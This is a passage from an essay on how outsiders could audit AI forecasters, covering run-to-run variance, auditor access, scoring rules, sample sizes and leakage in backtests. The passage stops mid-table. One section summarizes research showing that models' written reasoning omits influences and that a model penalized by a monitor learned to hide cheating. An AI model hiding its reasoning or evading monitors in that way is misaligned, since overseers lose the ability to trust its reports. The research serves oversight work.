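Unlike a regression, an AI forecaster usually gives different answers when run again on the same inputs. Alur and colleagues found that individual runs were unstable because an agent might miss a key fact, settle on the wrong historical rate or produce an odd answer by chance. This makes stress tests harder to interpret. Suppose an AI puts the chance that a tax cut creates more than 100,000 jobs at 30%, and repeated runs vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. An auditor removes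 one article from the inputs and gets 26%. Two runs with identical inputs would differ by at least that much nearly two-thirds of the time, so the drop is weak evidence that the article affected the forecast.

Repetition solves this at a price. With 100 runs on each side, the standard error of the difference between the averages is

6 × √(2/100) ≈ 0.85 points,

and a fall of 4 points would stand out clearly. At $8 a run, which is what FutureSearch's forecast about common colds cost, the comparison would cost $1,600. Testing each of that forecast's 212 sources in the same way would take 21,300 runs and about $170,000. A finance ministry could pay that for an important decision, but a professor and two graduate students probably couldn't. The auditor would also need a fixed archive of documents. Agents that choose their own searches may respond to a missing article by finding the same fact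 somewhere else.

Rerunning the AI is more useful when its forecasts vary between runs. Someone who wanted a high forecast for the tax cut could run the AI fifty times and publish the highest result, which would typically be 43 or 44%. An outsider who ran it a hundred times would see that most results were close to 30%.

That check works only if the outsider is running the same model. Companies update their models, and a forecast that falls from 30% to 22% between September and November may reflect news, chance or a new version. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), users currently have no way to check which model produced a response. A service that routes requests between models could substitute another to save money. Anthropic and its academic collaborators propose a cryptographic solution in which the provider commits to one model in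 advance and then supplies a proof with each response that this model produced it. The proof would show only that the right model had run. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the prototype's overhead at 70 to 95 times. If the whole $8 went on computing, a proved forecast would cost around $560 to $760, which is reasonable for one published figure but not for 21,300 test runs.

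### Can written reasons stand in for code?

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that text recorded the process that produced the answer, auditors could read it as they would a program, and most of the pessimist's case would be wrong.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning includes what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers knew that the hint had caused the change, and they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, a reader would have seen an argument for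 the answer but no sign that the hint had changed it.

Those models are old, and the questions were easy enough to answer without much written working. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) got more encouraging results in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. When a task was so hard that models had to work through it in writing, the text revealed much more, and the models needed considerable help to hide what they were doing. A forecast that draws on 212 sources probably depends on written working more than a multiple-choice answer does. But the last step, from a list of considerations to 7% rather than 15%, is short enough for a model to take without writing anything down.

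The Bridgewater system provides an example from forecasting. Alur and colleagues noticed that models often gave 95% for outcomes that were certain, and explained that unexpected things might happen. An auditor would find that explanation sensible, but Alur and colleagues think the caution more likely comes from training on human feedback, in which case it would appear regardless of the evidence. The system's final formula widens the gap between the stated reasons and the forecast. In the squaring example, the agents' arguments support 70%, but the system publishes 84%, which no agent argued for.

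Written reasons can still help auditors find faults. Alur and colleagues first had a language model act as a supervisor, reading all the agents' forecasts and choosing a final figure, and it did substantially worse than a simple average. Its reasoning suggested that it gave too much weight to outliers, and its poor accuracy was independent evidence of this, so they redesigned the supervisor. An auditor can similarly turn Chen and colleagues' experiment into a stress test by planting something in the inputs, such as a note that a famous economist expects 60%, and checking whether the forecast moves and whether the reasons mention the economist.

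Developers can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it whenever a second AI saw signs of cheating in its written reasoning. As they report in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it. A company that trained a forecaster to write reasons that satisfy auditors could get the same result without intending to. Auditors would therefore need to know how the company had trained the reasoning and to see the raw text rather than a tidied summary. It is still unclear how much the raw text of the newest models reveals. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a four-month investigation inside OpenAI of whether models try to subvert human control, and one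 of its four topics is whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable.

### What access auditors would need

The parts of replication that are still possible require four things from the company. It has to keep a frozen copy of the version that made the forecast, or auditors will be rerunning and stress-testing a different forecaster. It has to log the inputs, including every document the agents retrieved and every instruction they received. It has to timestamp each forecast when the system makes it, including unpublished ones, so that nobody can choose among them afterwards. And it has to let auditors query the frozen copy thousands of times, with inputs they choose, before the government decides.

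A company could still make claims about its forecast that outsiders can test. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research proposes building safety assessments around verifying or falsifying developers' specific claims. For a forecast, the company might state that a named version of its AI produced it, that it is the average of 100 runs, and that removing any single document moves it by less than 3 points. Auditors could check all of this without knowing how the AI reached its answer.

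AI companies have begun to give outsiders some of this access, though to judge safety rather than forecasts. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 15 October, announced that Anthropic had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the six researchers have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, including information about the design of its models.

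OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for four outside organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's offer of saved model versions, source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on what each assessment needs. As written, the offer covers frozen versions and much of the logging. The right to query is more limited. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models, their raw reasoning and many past transcripts. Transluce can use some of its own tests, but OpenAI decides on any further access, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An auditor under such terms could run the Uzbekistan test on a released model, but if a government relied on an unreleased one, the public would not see the result.

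Access to staff is limited too. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help assessors find their blind spots, and that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The restriction would matter somewhat less for a forecast, because employees can't explain a superhuman forecaster's judgement, though they do know which data went into training and which parts of the software break.

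OpenAI, in its statement to NPR, and Anthropic, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), both say that no standards yet exist for this kind of access. In the first results from Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers may still have to take much of the assessment on trust. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had already objected to such an arrangement in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), arguing that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Her objection also applies to forecasts, since an auditor's unexplained approval would give a parliament a second opinion that it couldn't check.

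The access allowed METR to disagree with the company. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's view that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. However, METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it.

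## Scoring forecasts against outcomes

An outsider can keep a forecaster's track record without the access that embedded evaluators need. It takes only the questions, the probabilities, the dates on which the forecaster gave them, and the outcomes. The scorer doesn't need to understand how the forecaster works, so a finance ministry could score an AI and a panel of professors in the same way. This makes a track record an obvious check to try on a superhuman forecaster.

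Scoring forecasts against outcomes requires some safeguards. A timestamped log of every forecast stops a company from hiding its failures, and someone other than the company should choose the questions. An outside auditor also needs enough questions to tell skill from luck and a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities.

### Rules that reward honesty

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. The rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. Some natural-looking rules aren't proper. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, so that a forecast of 30% gets a penalty of 0.7 if the event happens and 0.3 if it doesn't. A forecaster that thinks the chance is 30% and reports it has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Reporting 0% lowers the expected penalty to 0.30,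 so the rule encourages exaggeration.

The Brier score squares the distance, which removes that incentive. Let q be the true probability and p the reported one. The event happens with probability q and costs (1 − p)², and otherwise the forecaster pays p². The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term, q(1 − q), measures how unpredictable the event is, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second is the squared error in the reported probability, which is zero only when p equals q. If q is 30%, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21, while reports of 0% and 60% both have an expected score of 0.30.

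An auditor never observes q, but the first term is the same for everyone who answers the same question, so it cancels when the auditor subtracts one forecaster's score from another's. Over many questions, the auditor can therefore tell which of two forecasters is closer to the true probabilities without knowing those probabilities.

The logarithmic score is also proper. It depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and it penalizes confident mistakes much more severely than the Brier score does. The worst possible Brier score is 1, whereas a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score.

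Even a proper scoring rule can fail to reward honest probabilities when only the top scorer wins. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives the example of a forecaster in 2023 answering questions about American politics in 2025, when the 2024 presidential election is a toss-up. A forecaster who gives honest probabilities gets a middling score. One who answers every question as if a particular candidate had already won gets an excellent score half the time and a terrible score the other half. This gamble scores worse on average, but in a large field the winner will probably be someone who gambled and guessed right. An auditor should therefore be wary of a company that enters many versions of its AI and advertises the best one.

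### Calibration and resolution

An auditor can measure the two parts of accuracy separately. Three forecasters might answer the same 200 questions, 100 of which turn out "yes". The first says 50% every time. The second sorts the questions into two groups of 100 and says 80% for one group, where 80 turn out "yes", and 20% for the other, where 20 do. The third uses the same groups but says 95% and 5%.

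| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 80% or 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 95% or 5% | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.1825 |

Calibration error is the squared gap between a stated probability and how often the events given that probability happened, averaged over the questions. For the third forecaster it is (0.95 − 0.80)² = 0.0225. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared gap between how often the events given each probability happened and how often all the events happened, also averaged over the questions. For the same forecaster it is (0.80 − 0.50)² = 0.09. The Brier score equals the score for always giving the overall frequency (0.25), minus resolution, plus calibration error.

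The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated but useless. The third is overconfident but knows as much as the second, and an outsider could correct its forecasts by reading 95% as 80% and 5% as 20%. Bridgewater's system applies the opposite correction, moving underconfident forecasts away from 50%. No such formula can add resolution, because that requires knowledge about the events.

### How many questions an audit needs

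Two forecasters answer questions about events that each have a 50% chance of happening. One always says 50% and the other always says 60%. When an event happens, the 60% forecast scores 0.16 and the 50% forecast scores 0.25, so the worse forecaster wins that question by 0.09. When the event doesn't happen, the worse forecaster loses by 0.11. The worse forecaster therefore loses by an average of 0.01 per question, which matches the formula above for an error of 10 percentage points. But the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.1, ten times that average, so after 20 questions the worse forecaster still has a one-in-four chance of being ahead.

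The standard formula for the number of questions needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 ÷ 0.01)² = 7.84 × 100 = 784.

The 1.96 limits the risk of declaring a difference between equally good forecasters to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.01. Detecting smaller errors takes far more questions. If the worse forecaster had said 55% instead of 60%, the auditor would need 3,136 questions.

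These figures assume independent questions. Suppose instead that the 784 questions come in 49 batches of 16, and that the differences within a batch have a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because its questions all depend on the same election. The whole set is then worth only about 143 independent questions. Schötz made the same objection to treating neighbouring provinces as separate evidence in the Potsdam climate study.

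In a small sample, one result can account for much of a forecaster's lead. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), published by Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, compares its team with the prediction market Polymarket on 16 US Senate races. It gives Brier scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the market, assuming that Mary Peltola won the undecided race in Alaska. In Iowa, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52% chance and the market gave him 43%. He won. If he had lost, the superforecasters' lead of 0.015 would have shrunk to about 0.004. They were also more confident than the market about the Democrats in Ohio and Michigan, so a national swing towards the Republicans could have worsened their scores in several races at once.

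### Are AI forecasters better than people yet?

ForecastBench is a public test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions are "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as share prices and conflict statistics. The rest are "market" questions, which come from prediction platforms and more often call for judgement about one-off events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025) reported that superforecasters still outperformed every model.

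By July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, had changed its assessment. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* tests whether the leading systems differ from superforecasters in overall accuracy. The p-value, which is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, if the two were equally accurate, was 0.41 for a system from the company Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All four are well above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI had done before.

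A high p-value is weak evidence of equality, because a small sample tends to produce one whether or not the forecasters differ. The Institute also cautioned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the humans and the newer AIs answered different questions. It compared them by adjusting statistically for difficulty, and this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The Institute concluded that the results fit parity better than AI superiority, and announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. In November, after talking to people at the Institute, Alexander (2026) still relied on the July result in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI now equals or beats top human performance on ordinary questions. AI did significantly worse on conditional forecasts, which matter most for policy, when the Institute tested it about a year earlier.

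Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the July comparison because the human baseline comes from individuals who worked largely alone in July 2024 and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams. It also argues that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions. Finally, it cites an earlier finding that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts, which suggests that the model was mostly copying them.

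Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, since an $8 forecast of equal quality would threaten its business. Its objections should therefore be checked, and most can be. The Institute concedes the problem with the old baseline, and the copying question can be tested on public data. Good Judgment's statement that language models haven't matched superforecasters in its client work is harder to use because the company calls the sample small and gives no figures.

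Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI matched the market but did not beat it. According to its explanations, the AI relied heavily on market-based trackers. According to Good Judgment, superforecasters beat the market in September 2025 by holding at 100% for a rate cut while the market stood in the low 90s. At 92%, the market's Brier score would have been 0.0064 against a perfect zero, which is a tiny difference on a single decision.

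Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem of the old baseline by having people and AI bots answer the same new questions, as described in its *FutureEval Spring Results*. Ten professional forecasters had three days for each of 99 questions and could discuss them with one another. The bots had the last hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using other questions, so that a bot couldn't be chosen because of lucky answers on the shared ones. It then compared the two teams' combined forecasts.

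On a yes-or-no question, the team score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the bots gave the actual outcome and the probability the professionals gave it. Zero means the two groups did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.03, roughly what they would score by giving the right answer 49% when the professionals gave it 60%. In spring 2026 they averaged −1.25, equivalent to about 59.3% against 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37.

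The gap was smaller still in summer. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. These figures for the gap and p-value imply a standard error of about 3 points, so the results are compatible with either team being about 6 points better. Metaculus would need more than a thousand tournaments of the same size to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.26 points.

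AIs have also done well in open competition. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that in August AIs held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, including first. But neither ForecastBench nor FutureEval has shown that AI is reliably better than the best people. If AI overtakes them gradually, it may be slightly superhuman for a long time before a track record can prove it.

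### An outsider rescores ForecastBench

In *The Copier Line* (August 2026), the pseudonymous writer Dominus tested ForecastBench's leaderboard using its public scoring code and 423,396 resolved forecasts on market questions. This required no access to the AIs, many of which are private systems under anonymous names.

ForecastBench gives forecasters a market price for each market question, taken ten days before their forecasts are due. To allow for difficulty, its software subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, so a negative result means that the forecaster beat the market. It then adds back the market's average score, 0.0769 in August, and converts the total to an index on which 100 is perfect and always saying 50% earns 50. The superforecasters' difference was −0.0173, which gives

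100 × (1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) = 75.6.

Dominus reproduced the published official score, then used the same data to examine whether the forecasters had improved on the market price at all.

Of 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price and none scored significantly better. Both results are corrected for the number of tests run.

Dominus isn't quite right to describe this as losing to the price the entrants were shown, because the scoring code uses the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days newer than the one in the prompts. The newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843 on the questions where both are known, so some of the 442 may have matched or beaten the price they were shown. In a separate count that uses the older price, 204 of 273 entries on the published leaderboard (75%) did no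 better than a forecaster who copied that price. The broad finding still holds, but 442 is too high a count for the claim in the headline.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to clearly beating the market. Their margins were 0.0220 and 0.0173, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before any correction for multiple tests. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which the Institute had singled out for its high score on the same leaderboard, based on many of the same questions.

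The reanalysis also shows that the market questions provide little evidence about parity. The superforecasters' record on them covers only 57 resolved questions. Judging by the published confidence intervals, a comparison with Cassi would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference in Brier score only if that difference were about 0.035 or more. A forecaster who was wrong by 19 percentage points on every question would have a Brier score of about 0.035.

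An experiment by ForecastBench partly supports Good Judgment's suspicion about copying. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the market price. The models scored 51.5 on the index without the price, barely better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it, still below the 70.9 they would have earned by copying it exactly. The experiment doesn't cover the leading systems, whose developers don't publish their prompts. A forecast close to the market price may be copied, or it may be an independent judgement that happens to agree. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that 36% looked "about right".

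The index was also misleading as a measure of change over time. The superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. It fell because the market's average Brier score, which is used to calculate everyone's index, rose by 37% as harder questions entered the pool. Dominus recommends reporting the difference from the market instead, and marking on the leaderboard the score that copying the market would earn.

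The reanalysis gave readers a way to interpret the scores, which the leaderboard had not. It did not expose a hidden error, since the Institute had already disclosed the effect of showing prices and explained its scoring method. Outsiders can reproduce and dispute the scoring of forecasts they could not have made themselves. Because the method and data are public, they can also correct one another, as the confusion between the two prices shows.

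### Why tests on past events leak the answers

Waiting for outcomes is slow. A backtest, or test on past events, could supply 784 questions in an afternoon. But Bridgewater's researchers found it hard to keep later news out of their backtest, and the answers can also leak in less obvious ways.

Sometimes a question's inclusion in a test reveals its answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. An AI that knows it is being tested in 2025, on questions with known answers, can infer that the answer is "no", because a "yes" could not be known until 2026. The researchers found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% of those in another were trivial for a similar reason.

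Even a few questions with leaked answers can distort a comparison. If a forecaster normally scores 0.16 and a tenth of the questions are leaked, its average improves by 0.016, to 0.144. That improvement is larger than the 0.01 difference that an auditor would need 784 clean questions to detect.

Leaks through search engines are hard to filter out. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, limiting results to the months before it won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024. One page was labelled 14 January but highlighted the prize. A search for "wuhan" restricted to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. Even if every page in those results were old, the search would still leak information about later events, because modern search engines rank old pages using what people later found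 important.

Leaks from training data are harder to police. Developers publish a cutoff date after which a model supposedly has no training data, but they intend it as a guide for users. In one test, a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 answered that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date. They could not be sure this was a leak, because newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October and the model might have guessed.

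A model may also have read human forecasts of the same events, in which case matching human accuracy proves little. Testers can reduce some of these leaks by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date, limiting searches to a frozen archive, and using events from after the model's release. Using later events, however, brings back much of the wait for outcomes. For an auditor who doesn't trust the company, forecasts that the company registered before the outcome are far better evidence than any backtest it ran itself.

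### Weather forecasting as the favourable case

Weather is one of the easiest subjects in which to build a forecasting track record. Forecasters predict the same quantities every day, observations arrive within hours or days, and the company that built the model doesn't control the measurements. Neighbouring weather stations don't provide independent evidence, but a forecasting centre can still build a long record within a year.

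AI models have done very well under these conditions. In *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) trained Google DeepMind's GraphCast on weather records from 1979 to 2017 and tested it on later weather. GraphCast beat the leading physics-based model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. In February 2025, the Centre began running its own AI model operationally alongside the physics-based one. Users can compare both models' forecasts with the recorded weather without understanding how either model works.

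Good scores on ordinary weather don't show that an AI model can forecast extremes. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed every storm of category 3 or higher from a model's training data, retrained it, and had it forecast category 5 storms. It consistently underestimated their strength. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast some strong storms there, apparently by using what it had learned from storms elsewhere. The test was possible because a weather model is small enough to retrain, and its training archive is orderly enough for the researchers to be sure that the deleted storms were gone.

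Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness without retraining any models. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, they compared GraphCast and other AI models with the European physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The physics-based model did better, and the AI models' errors grew as the weather went further beyond the old record. Average scores had barely revealed this weakness because record-breaking weather is rare. In a set of 784 independent questions, an event with a one-in-500 chance would be expected only once or twice.

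## Where track records fail

A government would consult a superhuman forecaster about particular decisions, so it needs a way to get from a good record to confidence in the next forecast. The reasoning would go like this:

1. The AI has scored well on past questions.
2. A forecaster that knew nothing about the subject would not have scored so well.
3. The new question is similar to the past ones.
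4. Publishing the forecast will not change the outcome.
5. Therefore the new forecast is probably about as accurate as the past ones.

Outsiders can establish the first premise by keeping score. Any of the other three can be false even when the scores are excellent.

### Passing a test without knowledge

Suppose an auditor checks only whether a forecaster's average forecast of rain matches how often it rained. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, show how someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass. The forecaster says 50% on the first day, then 100% whenever the forecasts so far add up to less than the number of rainy days, and 0% whenever they add up to more. If the first day is rainy, the forecasts total 0.5 against one rainy day, so the next forecast is 100%. The totals are then 1.5 against 2 if it rains again and 1.5 against 1 if it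 doesn't. The gap stays at half a day whatever the weather does, so after 100 days the average forecast is half a percentage point from the actual frequency of rain.

Calibration can also be faked, though this is harder because the frequencies have to match separately for each probability the forecaster uses. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who chooses probabilities partly at random can become almost perfectly calibrated on any sequence of weather, again without knowing anything about the weather. The randomness is necessary because an opponent who controlled the weather and knew a forecaster's fixed rule could make it fail by sending rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and sunshine otherwise.

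Foster and Vohra's survey *Calibration* (2011) outlines a proof from game theory. Suppose an opponent chooses the weather and has to reveal the plan in advance, including the odds of any dice used to carry it out. The forecaster could then work out each day's chance of rain and announce it, rounded to the nearest 10%. Those forecasts would be well calibrated in the long run, so the forecaster has a good reply to every plan. According to the minimax theorem, when one player's gain is the other's loss and both may randomize, it makes no difference who commits first. So there must be a single randomized method that works against every plan, and it will also work against real weather.

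In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni extended this argument to every test that meets two conditions. The test must produce a result after a fixed number of days, and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities must be very likely to pass, whatever those probabilities are. Both conditions sound desirable to an auditor. Foster and Vohra point out that keeping the test secret doesn't help, because the forecaster can prepare for a random choice among all the tests the auditor might use.

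Olszewski and Sandroni proved that even unlimited data don't solve the problem if the auditor sees only the forecasts the forecaster made. The tests that do work also use forecasts for situations that have not arisen, such as what the forecaster would say on Wednesday if Tuesday turned out wet. A human forecaster could hardly write down all of these forecasts in advance, but a company could give auditors a frozen copy of its AI to question about hypothetical situations. Even then, the auditors might have to wait a very long time. Olszewski and Sandroni show in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* that if the forecaster may propose any theory, a clever but ignorant forecaster can avoid rejection for any number of periods set in advance.

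These theorems assume a forecaster that knows how it will be tested and cares only about passing. Some of the methods they prove to exist may also be impossible to carry out in practice. Foster and Vohra describe a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers efficiently, and much commercial encryption relies on that being hard to do. A different score easily exposes the rain trick. If rain falls at random on half of all days, a forecaster who says 0% or 100% will have a Brier score of about 0.5, twice as bad as someone who always says 50%. The theorems therefore support a fairly narrow practical lesson, that an auditor shouldn't take good calibration as proof of knowledge, especially from a company that knew calibration was the test.

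However, a Brier score can only be judged by comparison. A score of 0.16 is excellent if the events were nearly unpredictable, but poor if another forecaster could have scored 0.02.

### Rival experts and agreed tests

Comparing two forecasters removes much of the difficulty. In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) prove that a simple test can identify which of two experts knows the true probabilities, to any desired degree of certainty and within a fixed time. In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) give the example of two experts who put the chance of a rise in unemployment at 40% and 30%. Over the periods when they make these forecasts, unemployment can't rise both 40% and 30% of the time. Feinberg and Stewart's test therefore checks each expert's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts. An expert who knows the true probabilities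 will pass no matter what the others do. An ignorant expert tested alongside an informed one will fail in all but a small set of possible worlds, in a technical sense of "small".

A track record can take decades to show which of two experts is right. Suppose that every quarter, the first expert gives a 40% chance that unemployment will rise and the second gives 30%. Each rise multiplies the odds in favour of the first expert by 4/3 (0.4 divided by 0.3), and each quarter without a rise multiplies them by 6/7 (0.6 divided by 0.7). If 40% is correct, the odds take an average of about 133 quarters, or 33 years, to go from even to 20 to 1.

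The guarantees also assume that one of the experts knows the true probabilities. Foster and Vohra report a later proof that if no expert knows them, each can still pass a test designed to identify one who does. Feinberg and Stewart offer a stricter test that two ignorant experts almost never pass together, but it sometimes fails an expert who is right. A superhuman AI can be compared only with human teams and weaker AIs. Beating them would show that it forecasts better than they do, but not how close its forecasts are to the true probabilities.

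Another approach is to agree in advance on a list of tests. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes an imagined medical board auditing a program that predicts whether patients will survive for five years. The board receives patients' files along with outcomes, which are either real or simulated from the program's probabilities. In the simulated files, about 70% of the patients given a 70% chance of surviving do so. The program passes if no test on the list can tell the two kinds of file apart by more than a small margin.

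If the board also sees the program's predictions for these patients, passing roughly means being calibrated both overall and within every group on a list. Suppose an AI gives each of 200 regions a 30% chance of gaining jobs from a tax cut, and 60 of them do. It looks perfectly calibrated overall, but if 50 of the 100 rural regions gained jobs and only 10 of the 100 urban ones did, a test that checks the two groups separately will expose the error.

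Dwork and colleagues also show that auditors who can put their own questions to the program can run much stronger tests with the same computing power, if certain problems are as hard as computer scientists believe. The auditor can use the program's answers to easier questions to check its answers to harder ones. For example, suppose a program reports how many groups of five people in a large network are all friends with one another. An auditor who can't count them directly can go through the network person by person, ask the program how many such groups of four exist among that person's friends, add up the answers and divide by five. In this rare case, a weak auditor can check a much stronger program because an exact rule connects the easy questions to the hard one. Few questions about next year's economy have such a rule.

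A program can pass every test on the list and still be wrong. Suppose half of the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no test on the list can separate the two groups. A program that says 50% for everyone will pass. If a superhuman forecaster makes mistakes too subtle for people to recognise, the list probably won't include a test that catches them. The board's files also come from past patients, so even a perfect result is weak evidence of how well a program will forecast for a patient, or a policy, unlike any in the files.

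### When a new policy changes behaviour

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that models fitted to past data are a poor guide to new policies, because people change their behaviour when the rules change. Economists call this the Lucas critique. Suppose all twenty tax changes in the finance ministry's data were cuts that lasted only a year. Employers knew the full tax would return, so they took on few permanent staff. The ministry's equation might have forecast the effect of every temporary cut perfectly. A permanent cut could still create far more jobs than the equation predicts, and nobody could tell this from its record.

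Lucas wanted economists to model how people make the decisions behind the data, such as how an employer weighs the cost of a new worker over several years, because this should change less when policy changes. An AI that has read about permanent tax cuts in dozens of countries may model these decisions better than any ministry. But outsiders who can't follow its reasoning would have to test it on actual policy changes, which are much rarer than quarterly employment figures.

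A model can forecast accurately and still estimate cause and effect badly. A shop that raises its prices when demand is strong may sell most in the weeks when prices are highest. A model trained on the shop's records can forecast sales well by treating a high price as a sign of strong demand, but it may then predict that raising the price in a quiet week will increase sales. *From Forecasting to World Modeling* (2026) tests several ready-made forecasting models on this kind of problem. When prices responded to demand, more data improved the models' forecasts but not their estimates of what would have happened at a different price.

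The researchers also gave the models instruments, which are variables that affect sales only through the price, such as a supplier's costs. Treating the instruments as ordinary data made some models' forecasts more accurate but their estimates of the effect of price less accurate. Anyone who chose a model by its forecasting record could therefore end up with one of the worst for setting prices. Unlike these models of numerical data, a language model may know from its reading that higher prices usually reduce sales, but a good forecasting score wouldn't show whether it had used that knowledge.

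### Forecasts for policies nobody adopts

If an AI forecasts that a tax cut would create 120,000 jobs and parliament rejects the tax cut, nobody can find out whether the forecast was right. Prediction markets refund bets on such questions. An auditor has to leave them out of the track record, which can seriously distort it. Suppose a government asks an AI about 100 policies, adopts the 20 it recommends and drops the 80 it advises against. Only the 20 favourable forecasts can be scored, so the AI could have a perfect record even if it was wrong about every policy it opposed.

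When parliament does pass the cut, nobody sees what would have happened without it. The AI's forecast may also answer a different question from the one parliament is asking. A conditional probability describes what tends to happen in the situations where parliament cuts the tax, and those situations may differ from the rest. Suppose a recession threatens in half of all years. Parliament cuts the tax in 80% of those years and in 20% of the others, and the cut always lowers the chance of job losses by 10 percentage points:

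| | Chance of job losses with the cut | Chance of job losses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Recession threatens | 70% | 80% |
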